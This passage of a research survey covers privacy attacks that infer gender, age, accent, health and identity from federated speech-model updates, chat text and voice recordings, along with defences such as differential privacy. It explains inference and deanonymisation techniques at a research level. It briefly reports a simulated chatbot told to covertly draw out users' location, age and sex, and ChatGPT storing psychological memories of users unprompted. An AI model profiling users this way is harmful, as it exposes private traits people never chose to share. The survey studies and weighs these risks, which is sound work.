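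The attack worked even though the researchers had rescaled each speaker's features to the same average and spread, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost did. The classifier must therefore have relied on more than men having lower voices on average.

They suggest that CREMA-D was harder to attack because its many speakers produce more varied updates. But the attacker also had only 22 people to learn from, compared with more than 100 in the other cases, which could explain the gap just as well. The CREMA-D result is still the most useful for judging the risk to strangers, because the other two test the attack on only ten and twelve people.

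FedSGD leaked more than FedAvg in 15 of the 18 comparisons, probably because averaging over several steps blurs the details. The difference was too small to make FedAvg a defence.

### Why the first layer leaks most

Feng, Hashemi and colleagues also ran the attack on one layer's update at a time. With FedSGD, the IEMOCAP dataset and the NPC encoder, the attacker was right 95% of the time from the first layer, 76% from the second and 58% from the third. With FedAvg, the attacker learned little from the later layers in any combination and was right 50% to 61% of the time.

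The arithmetic of a simple layer explains much of this. Each unit in the layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products, and adds one more parameter called a bias. For a single recording, the gradients are:

gradient of the weight from input i to unit j = xᵢ × dⱼ

gradient of the bias of unit j = dⱼ

Here xᵢ is the input and dⱼ measures how the error changes with that unit's output. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives xᵢ. For example, if feature 7 of a recording is 0.8 and dⱼ is 0.5, the weight gradient is 0.4 and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives back 0.8. An update based on twenty recordings mixes twenty such products, so the division is no longer exact, but the mixture still depends directly on the speaker's acoustic features. Later layers receive inputs that have already passed through a network learning to predict emotion.

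In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in speech recognition, where the stakes were higher because the attack recovered identity. They fine-tuned a speech recogniser on about four minutes of speech per person, ran each person's version and the original on the same unrelated recordings, and measured how the outputs of a given layer differed. Those differences worked as a voiceprint. At the first layer, the equal error rate was 0.86%, meaning the attack could be set so that it wrongly matched strangers less than 1% of the time and missed true matches less than 1% of the time. At the top layer, the rate was 20.5%. The first-layer result may overstate the attack's accuracy, since the recogniser's input included a numerical description of the speaker.

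In some conditions an attacker can rebuild the speech itself. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) took the gradient of one client's one-second clip in a model that recognises spoken commands, searched for an input that would produce the same gradient, and turned that input back into sound. A speaker verification program accepted 90.5% of the 400 rebuilt clips as the original speaker when the model's input was a spectrogram, but 2.5% when it was a more compressed summary of the spectrum. Each gradient came from a single clip, and a client that trains on dozens of recordings before reporting would be harder to attack.

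*Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the gender attack on emotion models to age and race, and reports success rates of about 83% to 85% for all three traits on CREMA-D.

### Speech-to-text models leak different traits

Many speech products fine-tune a large pre-trained model instead of training a small one from scratch. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tested three such speech-to-text models, with each simulated user fine-tuning on a single utterance. The crude attack keeps only the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each block of parameters, which reduces the 244 million parameters of Whisper-small to 1,916 numbers. It averages these numbers over known speakers in each group, then assigns a new speaker to the group with the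 nearest average.

Every test has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is about 50%. Dysarthria is a speech disorder, caused in these speakers by cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% | 70 men |
| Accent: native or non-native English | 100% | 80% | 93% | 200, a quarter of them for testing |
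| Dysarthria or none | 59% | 76% | 81% | 15 |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% | 24 actors |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% | 24 actors |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% | 24 actors |
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% | 200, a quarter of them for testing |

Al-Ali and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training data. A model makes larger errors on speech unlike its training data, and larger errors produce larger and more distinctive updates. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks read by native English speakers of both sexes, so a Korean accent would be unfamiliar to them but a woman's voice would not.

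The attack on Wav2Vec2 could tell ten accents apart with at least 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning the shared model on 137 recordings by other speakers with those accents reduced accuracy to 20% or below for every accent (guessing would give about 10%). The attack still worked well on five accents outside that training (Japanese, Italian, German, Polish and Macedonian), with F1 scores from 0.82 to 1.00. A company could reduce this leak by training on more varied speech before release, which would also help the model understand more people, but users whose way of speaking the company had overlooked would still be exposed.

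The fall may have another cause. An attacker builds examples from a simulated copy of the shared model, and these go out of date when that model changes. Al-Ali and colleagues do not say whether they rebuilt the examples from the fine-tuned model. If they did not, some of the fall may reflect an outdated attack, which a real attacker could update after receiving each new version of the model. For the five new accents, the researchers did train new shadow models, and the attack succeeded.

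The samples are also small. The emotion tests used 48 clips, so Whisper's 83% accuracy on calm and angry speech comes from 40 correct answers. Based on the reported confidence intervals, Whisper's emotion and dysarthria results are reliable, but the other two models often did no better than chance.

The age result is surprisingly strong, because age is hard to infer from a voice. When Bourrel and colleagues probed similar encoders, they reached an F1 of only about 0.4 in sorting speakers into five age bands. Separating two widely spaced bands is easier, but 94% to 100% is still remarkable from four statistics per block and a single reading of one passage. If the older men tended to record on different equipment, the attack could have detected the equipment rather than age. Al-Ali and colleagues describe no check for this.

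### Why gender leaks in one study and not the other

*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) reports classifiers that infer gender from raw audio with 99% accuracy. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues inferred it from model updates with 70% to 97% accuracy, and Al-Ali and colleagues with 46% to 64%. Even the 64% result is weak evidence of a leak, because the test group had about 50 people, so it means about 32 correct guesses when chance would give about 25.

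Prior training may partly explain the difference. The small emotion network had no earlier training on speech, so every speaker's recordings changed it a lot. The speech-to-text models already handled both sexes well and needed little adjustment.

But the two studies also differ in the attack and in the amount of speech. The emotion study's classifier was a neural network that took in the first layer's entire update, which has hundreds of thousands of values. The speech-to-text study kept only four numbers per block, and averaging can erase a pattern spread across many weights. Each simulated phone trained on dozens of utterances in the emotion study and on one in the speech-to-text study. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Running the stronger classifier on the speech-to-text updates would help separate them. Until someone does, the near-chance gender scores are weak evidence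 that those models keep gender private.

### Adding noise: differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one piece of data. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

If ε is 0.1, including a record can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.1), apart from a small allowance δ, so someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether the record was included. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

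Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, had each client add the noise before sending anything, so that users would not need to trust the server. The client first shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed size, which limits how much any recording can change it. It then adds random noise with standard deviation

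σ = Δ × √(2qT × ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that one recording can change the update, T is the number of rounds and q is the share of clients in each round. The formula comes from *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2020). More rounds give an observer more to work with, so they call for more noise.

The table shows UARs averaged over the three collections and two types of input. Chance is 25% for emotion, which has four classes, and 50% for gender.

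| ε | Emotion recognition | Gender attack, one update |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59% | 86% |
| 50 | 58% | 61% |
| 25 | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 57% | 51% |
| 5 | 54% | 50% |

At ε = 25 the attack is close to guessing, and emotion recognition drops by one or two points. But the server, which is the most likely attacker, receives an update every time a phone takes part. With 200 rounds and a tenth of the phones in each, it gets about 20 updates per phone. The noise is different each time while the speaker's gender stays the same, so combining the updates cancels much of the noise. An attacker with all of a phone's updates reached 82.3% at ε = 50, almost as high as with no noise. The extra updates helped little at ε = 10 and below, so 10 was the weakest tested setting that still protected against this attacker. It lowered emotion recognition by about two points on average. At ε = 5 the loss was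 larger, just over seven points on IEMOCAP with the hand-designed features. The attacker was trained on updates without noise, and one trained on noisy updates might do better.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. At ε = 50, e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the inequality rules out almost nothing, and even at ε = 5, e^ε is 148. Feng, Peri and Narayanan also set δ to 0.5. With that δ, a program that tossed a coin and published all the recordings if it landed heads would meet the definition. Under their formula, a more usual δ of 10⁻⁵ would need about four times as much noise for the same ε.

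Their definition also compares datasets that differ in one recording. A person's gender shows in all of their recordings, so hiding whether one recording was in the dataset does not hide their gender. Although the method has "user-level" in its name, the protection in the table is an experimental result against one attacker. To cover gender, a guarantee would have to compare datasets with and without everything a person contributed.

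*Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) gives a differential privacy guarantee for each user, with ε = 7.2 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and a 1.3% drop in performance at a large population scale. For emotion recognition, Mohammadi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Privacy and Accuracy in Federated Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, added noise on the client and reached ε = 1.92 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Accuracy fell by 4%, to between 65% and 70%. In their tests, training with noise was about ten times as resistant to attacks that reconstruct the input as training without it.

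### Filtering and hiding the updates

Noise obscures all the information in an update, including what the emotion model needs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Attribute Inference Attack for Speech Emotion Recognition*, instead changed the emotion model so that less private information reaches the update. A recurrent network, which reads the speech in sequence, drops some redundant features. An attention mechanism then weights the remaining features to emphasise those that matter for emotion. They report that a gender classifier's accuracy fell to chance while emotion recognition stayed accurate.

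That is a better tradeoff than noise gave, but a stronger attack, or one aimed at age or accent, might still succeed. A filter that keeps everything useful for recognising emotion will probably also keep some information about gender, because the two share acoustic features. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about a chosen trait, has the same problem.

Tan and colleagues altered the recordings before training by replacing the part of the voice description that carries a chosen trait, then synthesising the speech again. This protected the chosen trait and harmed emotion recognition less than adding noise to the updates did. But altering the age or race component did little to stop an attack that inferred gender, so the designer has to know in advance which trait an attacker will look for.

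All of these attacks need an individual client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the sum. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues considered such cryptography too demanding for systems with many devices, but *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of it in the federated system behind features of its Android keyboard. A sum over thousands of phones reveals little about any one of them, though users of that system had no way to check what the server was running.

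In Google's replacement, training data leaves the phone encrypted, and only a published program running inside protected hardware can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect the program and check its privacy guarantee. In a live test with an English keyboard model, Daly and colleagues matched the previous typing performance with a third of the previous privacy budget. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, while Whisper-small has 244 million. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations.

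## What can be inferred about a writer from emotional text?

People who write about their feelings usually send the text to a friend, an online forum, a counselling service or a chatbot, so it doesn't stay on their device as data does in federated learning. The company that runs the service then holds the full text. Its software may only label the emotion, but anyone with access to the text can run another program on it to infer the writer's age, home town or state of health.

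### How a message reveals its writer

Someone might type this invented message to a support chatbot:

> Awful day. The tram broke down again so I was late for handover, and the ward sister had a go at me in front of everyone. Cried in the toilets. Twelve years since I qualified and I still feel like a student. Mum's got the kids tonight, thank god.

An emotion classifier would probably label this text as sadness. The writer also states outright that they qualified twelve years ago, have children, and have a mother who can look after the children.

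Inferring other facts takes some knowledge of the world. "Handover" and "ward sister" suggest a hospital nurse, and "sister" as a title for a senior nurse is mainly British. Only a few British cities have trams. Few nurses qualify before 21, so the writer is probably at least 33. Many people fit this description, but a colleague or employer could quickly narrow it down.

Style gives weaker evidence. "Had a go at" and "mum" support the guess that the writer is British. A model would very likely guess that the writer is a woman because most nurses are women, but nothing in the message confirms it.

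Taking out "awful" and "cried" would make the emotion harder to label and leave almost all the other clues in place.

### From Reddit comments to web-searching agents

Researchers have long trained classifiers to guess an author's age or gender from their writing, but each trait needed its own labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that general language models could infer such traits from an instruction alone. They took 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, and two of the researchers spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models.

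GPT-4's first guess about a writer's personal attributes was right 85.5% of the time overall, including 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complains of getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

The 85.5% score measures agreement with human readers, because the labels came from people reading the same profiles. The labellers were reasonably certain of 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes. The score therefore covers cases in which a person had already found enough evidence to infer the attribute, in forums chosen because people talk about themselves there. A separate test of gender didn't depend on the labellers. GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time on tweets by 1,900 people whose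 gender was on record. The best specialised system in a 2018 competition reached 82.2% on a similar but not identical test.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that masks names, places, ages, dates and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases, but only from 78% to 64% on cases that took more reasoning. The tool removes stated facts but leaves most hints and all of the style. Staab and colleagues also point to a drop from 69% to 62% on the hardest cases, but there were so few of these that the drop probably comes from a single answer.

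Newer systems can sometimes identify a writer by name, as well as guess attributes from a prompt. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a web search tool and a summary of a person's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agents named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. These people had linked their profiles to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. The researchers also tested the agents on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Manual checks suggested that the agents correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research.

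An attacker may be able to infer a writer's traits without seeing the text. Some language models keep a recurrent state, a running memory that they update as they read. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports training a predictor on less than 0.2% of the numbers in this state for 300 synthetic authors. The predictor's estimates of age were wrong by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. It also beat simple guessing for sex, relationship status and education. This is the same kind of leak as in emotion models' representations, but computer-written personas may fit their demographic labels more neatly than real people do.

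Newer models still infer some personal facts better than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about users from their conversations received high scores 67% of the time for current residence and 45% for family composition.

### What a mental-health conversation reveals

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that are emotional from the start, whereas Reddit comments cover every subject. The researchers simulated the conversations because collecting real ones along with the speakers' medical details would itself have been a privacy risk.

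The study used 240 profiles from a US national health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in each profile. Its instructions, which a licensed psychotherapist reviewed, were to write casually, treat personal details as private and deflect sensitive questions. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated person sent about 12 messages on average. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and, for each of 21 attributes, listed up to three ranked guesses if it found evidence.

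The model found evidence for an average of nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. With first guesses alone, it correctly inferred about seven of the 21 attributes from an average conversation. In the worst case, it recovered 15 with three guesses allowed. Those attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a child and a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

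Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The real transcripts also contained evidence for about nine attributes each, but for different attributes. HOPE does not include the clients' true details, so the accuracy column applies only to the simulated conversations.

| Attribute | Simulated conversations with evidence | Real sessions with evidence | First guess correct |
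|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% | 95% |
| Distress level | 96% | 48% | 65% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% | 65% |
| Education | 28% | 60% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% |

A language model playing a distressed person talks mostly about symptoms, while real clients mention husbands, children and jobs in passing. The study therefore probably overstates how much a conversation reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about age and sex.

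At least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes was exposed in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six were exposed in 45% of them. These headline figures look stronger than they are because an attribute counted as exposed if any of three guesses was right. Three guesses cover every possible answer on the three-level distress scale and on two other attributes, which are yes-or-no questions about counselling. The first guess at distress level is more informative, as it was right 65% of the time, against 33% by chance.

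Longer conversations revealed more about the writer, but length explained only about 4% of the variation in exposure across the simulated conversations and 6% across the real sessions. This suggests that keeping a conversation short offers little protection. Wang and colleagues did not measure how exposure grows within a single conversation, because they compared whole conversations of different lengths and did not repeat the inference after each message. Conversations with more distressed people revealed no more than the others.

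Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out users' location, age and sex. The chatbot told invented stories about itself and asked friendly follow-up questions. Across 224 simulated conversations, its guesses about these facts were right 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

### What anonymised chat logs reveal

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT logs donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Just over a third of the roughly 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Of those, 11.6% were mainly about the user's mental state, personality or mood, and fewer than 2% stated an age or gender.

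The researchers then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They had the same model predict these traits for the remaining 1,057 users from their other messages. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size. The middle column is for a conventional classifier trained on text features.

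| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four bands) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model barely improved on the older method at predicting age. For gender, it recognised 89% of men and 50% of women, an unweighted average recall (UAR) of about 70%. Some of its success at predicting country may come from facts that users had stated. Zaman and Garimella's introduction describes removing named places and people, but their methods section uses that step only to count disclosures, so a question about traffic in Lagos might have stayed in the data. Brazilians were also identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

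The model was given the first 5% of each log, then the first 10%, and so on, to test how much history it needed. Among users whose trait it eventually got right and kept right, the median share needed was 5% for gender and country and 70% for age. The gender figure makes the model look better than it is, because a model inclined to answer "male" is right about men immediately, whatever they write. For women, the median was 20%. Users disclosed personal information throughout their logs, with an average of 52% of their personal messages in the first half. Deleting old conversations would therefore remove many stated facts, but a model could still guess a user's country from a few recent conversations.

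The model's explanations for its guesses showed four recurring stereotypes. It linked technical questions to men, technical skill to Westerners, fluent English to Americans, and modern interests to young people. It classed 165 of 360 women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the US or UK, and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

### Personality

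Personality is closer to emotion than nationality is, but it is harder for models to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a fairly small text model, to place each person at one of three levels on each of five personality traits. Accuracy was better than chance in several cases but not all. They highlight extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, accuracy was about 48%, so more than half the guesses were still wrong.

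The news report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives a top accuracy of 61%. The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories. A larger model might do better, but size alone may not be enough. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and two other language models on 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. It compared the models' inferences with the participants' own questionnaire answers and concluded that the models' ability was limited.

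Chatbots can store such guesses whether or not they are accurate. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries about 65 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details. When a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. OpenAI has since changed how the memory works.

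### Can writers predict and prevent these inferences?

Writers who could recognize which details reveal something about them could change those details before sending a text. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 adults in the US could do this. Each participant read four short synthetic comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Participants didn't know that only one attribute could be inferred from each comment. The researchers then revealed that attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it.

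Participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random ratings. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four right.

Their rewrites blocked the inference 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, blocked the inference 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer wording. Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change.

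One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the inference engine still identified Munich as the writer's location. A participant's rewrite prevented this by using "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and no longer describing the halls as ornate.

The researchers sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and succeeded least often, in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, replacing it with something more general in 67%, and adding ambiguity in 71%, though only about 14 rewrites used ambiguity. These rates can be compared with each other but not with the overall 28%, because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures.

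Writers would probably be worse at hiding an attribute outside the experiment, because nobody would tell them which one to hide, and an attacker with months of their messages could find the same fact in another message. But people might try harder with their own secrets than with a stranger's comment.

The results suggest that changing "had a go at me" to "told me off" in the nurse's message would hide little about the writer. Changing "the ward sister" to "my boss" and "the tram" to "my journey" would hide more, and an emotion classifier would probably still label the message as sadness.

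### Which of these results concern emotion recognition?

Software may not label text that expresses emotion, and a classifier can assign an emotion label to text that expresses none. General profiling, in which a model infers whatever traits it can, requires neither emotional text nor emotion labels. Reports of "emotional AI" that can tell who its users are are often based on profiling studies, so it helps to state what each study used.

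| Study | Text | Did software assign emotions? | What was inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments on many subjects | No | Eight personal attributes |
| Zaman and Garimella | Everyday ChatGPT use | No | Age, gender, country |
| Cögendez and colleagues | ChatGPT use, compared by topic | No | Personality |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews about emotional experiences | No | Personality |
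| Wang, Keedy and colleagues | Simulated mental-health conversations | Yes, a level of distress | 21 attributes |
| Volkova and Bachrach | Tweets | Yes | Demographic traits, from the labels |
| Jaiswal and Mower Provost | Transcripts of speech | Yes | Gender and membership, from the representation |

Only the last two studies bear directly on what an emotion recognition system reveals. The text models that Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested revealed gender less reliably than months of chat logs did when Llama analyzed them. The study by Wang, Keedy and colleagues comes close to testing what such a system reveals, since assigning someone a level of distress is a form of emotion recognition, but their model inferred the other attributes from the transcript, not from the distress level.

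The profiling studies matter because a company that runs emotion recognition on customers' messages could also use an ordinary language model to profile the writers from the same messages. The company could prevent this by deleting the messages after labelling them, but not by improving its emotion model.

It is still unclear whether people reveal more about themselves in emotional writing than in neutral writing. Cögendez and colleagues came closest to testing this, and their extraversion result suggests that conversations about relationships do reveal more about that trait. The opposite could easily be true for age or location, because a message about a delayed train may contain more clues than one about grief.

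### Could readers always do this?

People have always drawn conclusions about each other from what they write, and the evidence partly supports the objection that language models do nothing new. Human readers produced the labels in the study by Staab and colleagues, so GPT-4 could get credit only for facts that a person had already inferred. Lermen and colleagues likewise say that their agents use signals a skilled investigator would recognise.

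Staab and colleagues argue that the cost of profiling used to protect people. They put the human labelling at about $2,250 and the GPT-4 run at about $20, or roughly 4 cents per profile. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the humans also rated how certain and how difficult each label was. But even if they had worked ten times as fast, GPT-4 would have been eleven times cheaper. At these 2023 prices, profiling a million people would cost about $38,000 with GPT-4 and more than $4 million with human readers. Identifying someone by name costs more, at $1 to $4 per profile for the agents that Lermen and colleagues built, but they estimate that the same work could take a person hours.

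Models may also notice things that an unaided reader would miss. The human labellers could see which forum each comment came from, and 51 of their labels depended on it. GPT-4 got many of these right without the forum names. Most readers are also less skilled than an investigator. Participants in the rewriting study did little better than chance at recognising what a comment revealed about its writer.

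The objection that people could already learn these things by reading is strongest for a single target. A stalker or suspicious employer could learn a lot from an evening with one person's posts, and a language model mainly saves them time. The objection is much weaker for a company with a million support conversations, which nobody would have paid people to read for this purpose. Desmarais reports that the personality study's researchers similarly consider the risk small for an individual but major at large scale.

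Low-cost profiling also spreads mistakes more widely. An investigator who spends hours on one person may notice that a software engineer profiled as an American man is actually a woman from Lahore. A company that profiles all its customers for a few cents each is unlikely to check, and the errors that Zaman and Garimella found would mostly affect the same groups each time.

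## What can speech-capable language models infer from a voice?

A support chatbot that reads text messages receives only the writer's words. Many chatbots now accept speech too, and how much they receive about the speaker depends on how the developer handles the recording.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a language model reads the transcript. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) point out in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* that such a system cannot respond to tone of voice, because transcription discards it. If a caller sobs "everything is fine", the language model gets the same three words as it would from a cheerful caller.

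An audio language model takes in the sound itself. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of representations, the software joins them to the representations of the user's question, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence. Pitch, accent, hesitation, breath, a cough or a second voice in the room can all affect that answer.

*The Model Hears You* lists identity inference, biased decisions and emotion detection among the risks of this design. It asks developers to consider the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. A service that books train tickets, for example, could work from a transcript, though the transcript would still reveal something about the speaker. *SPARC* (2026) tested eight systems on transcripts alone and found that they could partly tell whether two passages came from the same person.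 They could also tell, slightly better than chance, whether two speakers shared a sex or an accent, but not whether they shared an age group.

As with text, an attacker who uses a language model no longer needs to train a classifier for each trait. Anyone can ask an audio language model about a speaker, so the risk depends on how accurate its answers are and how often it refuses to answer.

### The HearSay benchmark

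*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,064 real audio clips labelled for eight attributes. Most of the audio comes from public lectures. The researchers took the labels from the lecturers' official biographies and public records, and discarded any label that the records only implied. For weight they used an existing collection of 345 speakers, and for health a collection of coughs, sighs and laughter. They told the models to judge by the sound of the voice and ignore the words.

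A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy score, so a low score can mean either that the model often refused to answer or that it was bad at the task. The refusal rate, which was measured separately, helps tell these apart.

The table compares the scores with chance, assuming groups of equal size. The averages cover the nine models that the study lists as open-source.

| Attribute | Groups | Chance | Open models, accuracy | Best of all 13 models | Open models, refusals | GPT-4o-Audio, refusals |
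|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 63.4% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 0.1% | 54.4% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Social class | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 49.3% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% | 20.1% | 94.2% |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 5.3% | 65.0% |

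The open models inferred only gender reliably. They did somewhat better than chance on accent and slightly better than chance on age. Their average equaled chance on weight and was below chance on the other four attributes, partly because they refused to answer some questions. Even on the questions they answered, they were right about 32% of the time on income and 48% on health, which is no better than guessing.

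According to the study's summary, inference from audio beats random guessing by 46.4%. That equals the gap between the best model's 96.4% for gender and chance, so it should not be read as describing the other seven attributes.

The high scores in the "best" column are also suspect, since the best of 13 models will often beat chance by luck or by habitually favoring certain answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best scores on income (61%) and education (58%), but it was right only 8% of the time on social class, where guessing would give 33%. A model that could work out a speaker's income from their voice would be unlikely to do so badly on class.

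Grading is another source of error. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each free-text answer with the label, and the study's examples of correct answers suggest that it was lenient. An estimate of 50 to 60 years counts as correct for both a "senior adult" and "the elderly", and "Master's or Doctorate" counts as correct for a master's degree. In other cases the grading probably made models look worse. GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of the gender questions and was right on only about 12% of the rest. Guessing would be right about half the time, so many of its answers were probably evasions that the grader recorded as errors. If so, the model avoided answering more often than its refusal rate suggests.

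### Checking whether the models use the voice

A model may output "middle income" because of something in the voice or because it gives that answer for everyone. To distinguish these, Wang, Lin and colleagues asked each model the same questions repeatedly with empty audio and measured how often it gave each answer, which they call the blind bias rate. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time both with empty audio and with a recording, the recording probably made no difference.

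Qwen3-Omni-Flash and MiniCPM-o-2.6 changed their answers a lot when they received real audio. Kimi-Audio and MERaLION hardly changed theirs, especially on traits like income. But a changed answer isn't necessarily correct. A model could pass this test by replacing one stereotype with another, such as by switching from calling everyone middle-income to calling everyone with a polished delivery rich.

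The blind test also casts doubt on the 33% chance level for income. MERaLION never refused an income question and was right 51.7% of the time, the second-best score of the 13 models, although its answers barely depended on the audio. The most likely explanation is that about half of the clips have the label that MERaLION usually gives. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the groups as well balanced, but if one income group does cover half the clips, a model needs to beat 50% to show that it has inferred anything from the voice.

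The other control gave the models only a transcript of each clip, to check whether the words revealed the answer. Accuracy was well below that for audio, and below chance. This is good evidence that the models relied on sound for gender, but weaker evidence for the other attributes. A model that scores below chance is often declining to answer or giving answers that fit no category, so its score does not show how much it could have learned from the words.

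Wang, Lin and colleagues report that asking models to reason step by step raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on weight by 23.5%. The size of these effects is uncertain, because they describe the accent gain as a 4.5-fold improvement, which is inconsistent with the 28% that the same model scored in the main results.

### What newer models can do

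In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on five of the eight attributes, using HearSay's recordings. Accuracy here covers only the questions a model answered. The refusal rate is in brackets.

| Attribute | Chance | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 25% | 42% (4%) | 25% (4%) | 45% (1%) | 20% (21%) |
| Weight | 25% | 42% (3%) | 35% (4%) | 42% (0%) | 21% (92%) |
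| Income | 33% | 46% (3%) | 52% (0%) | 45% (0%) | 50% (98%) |
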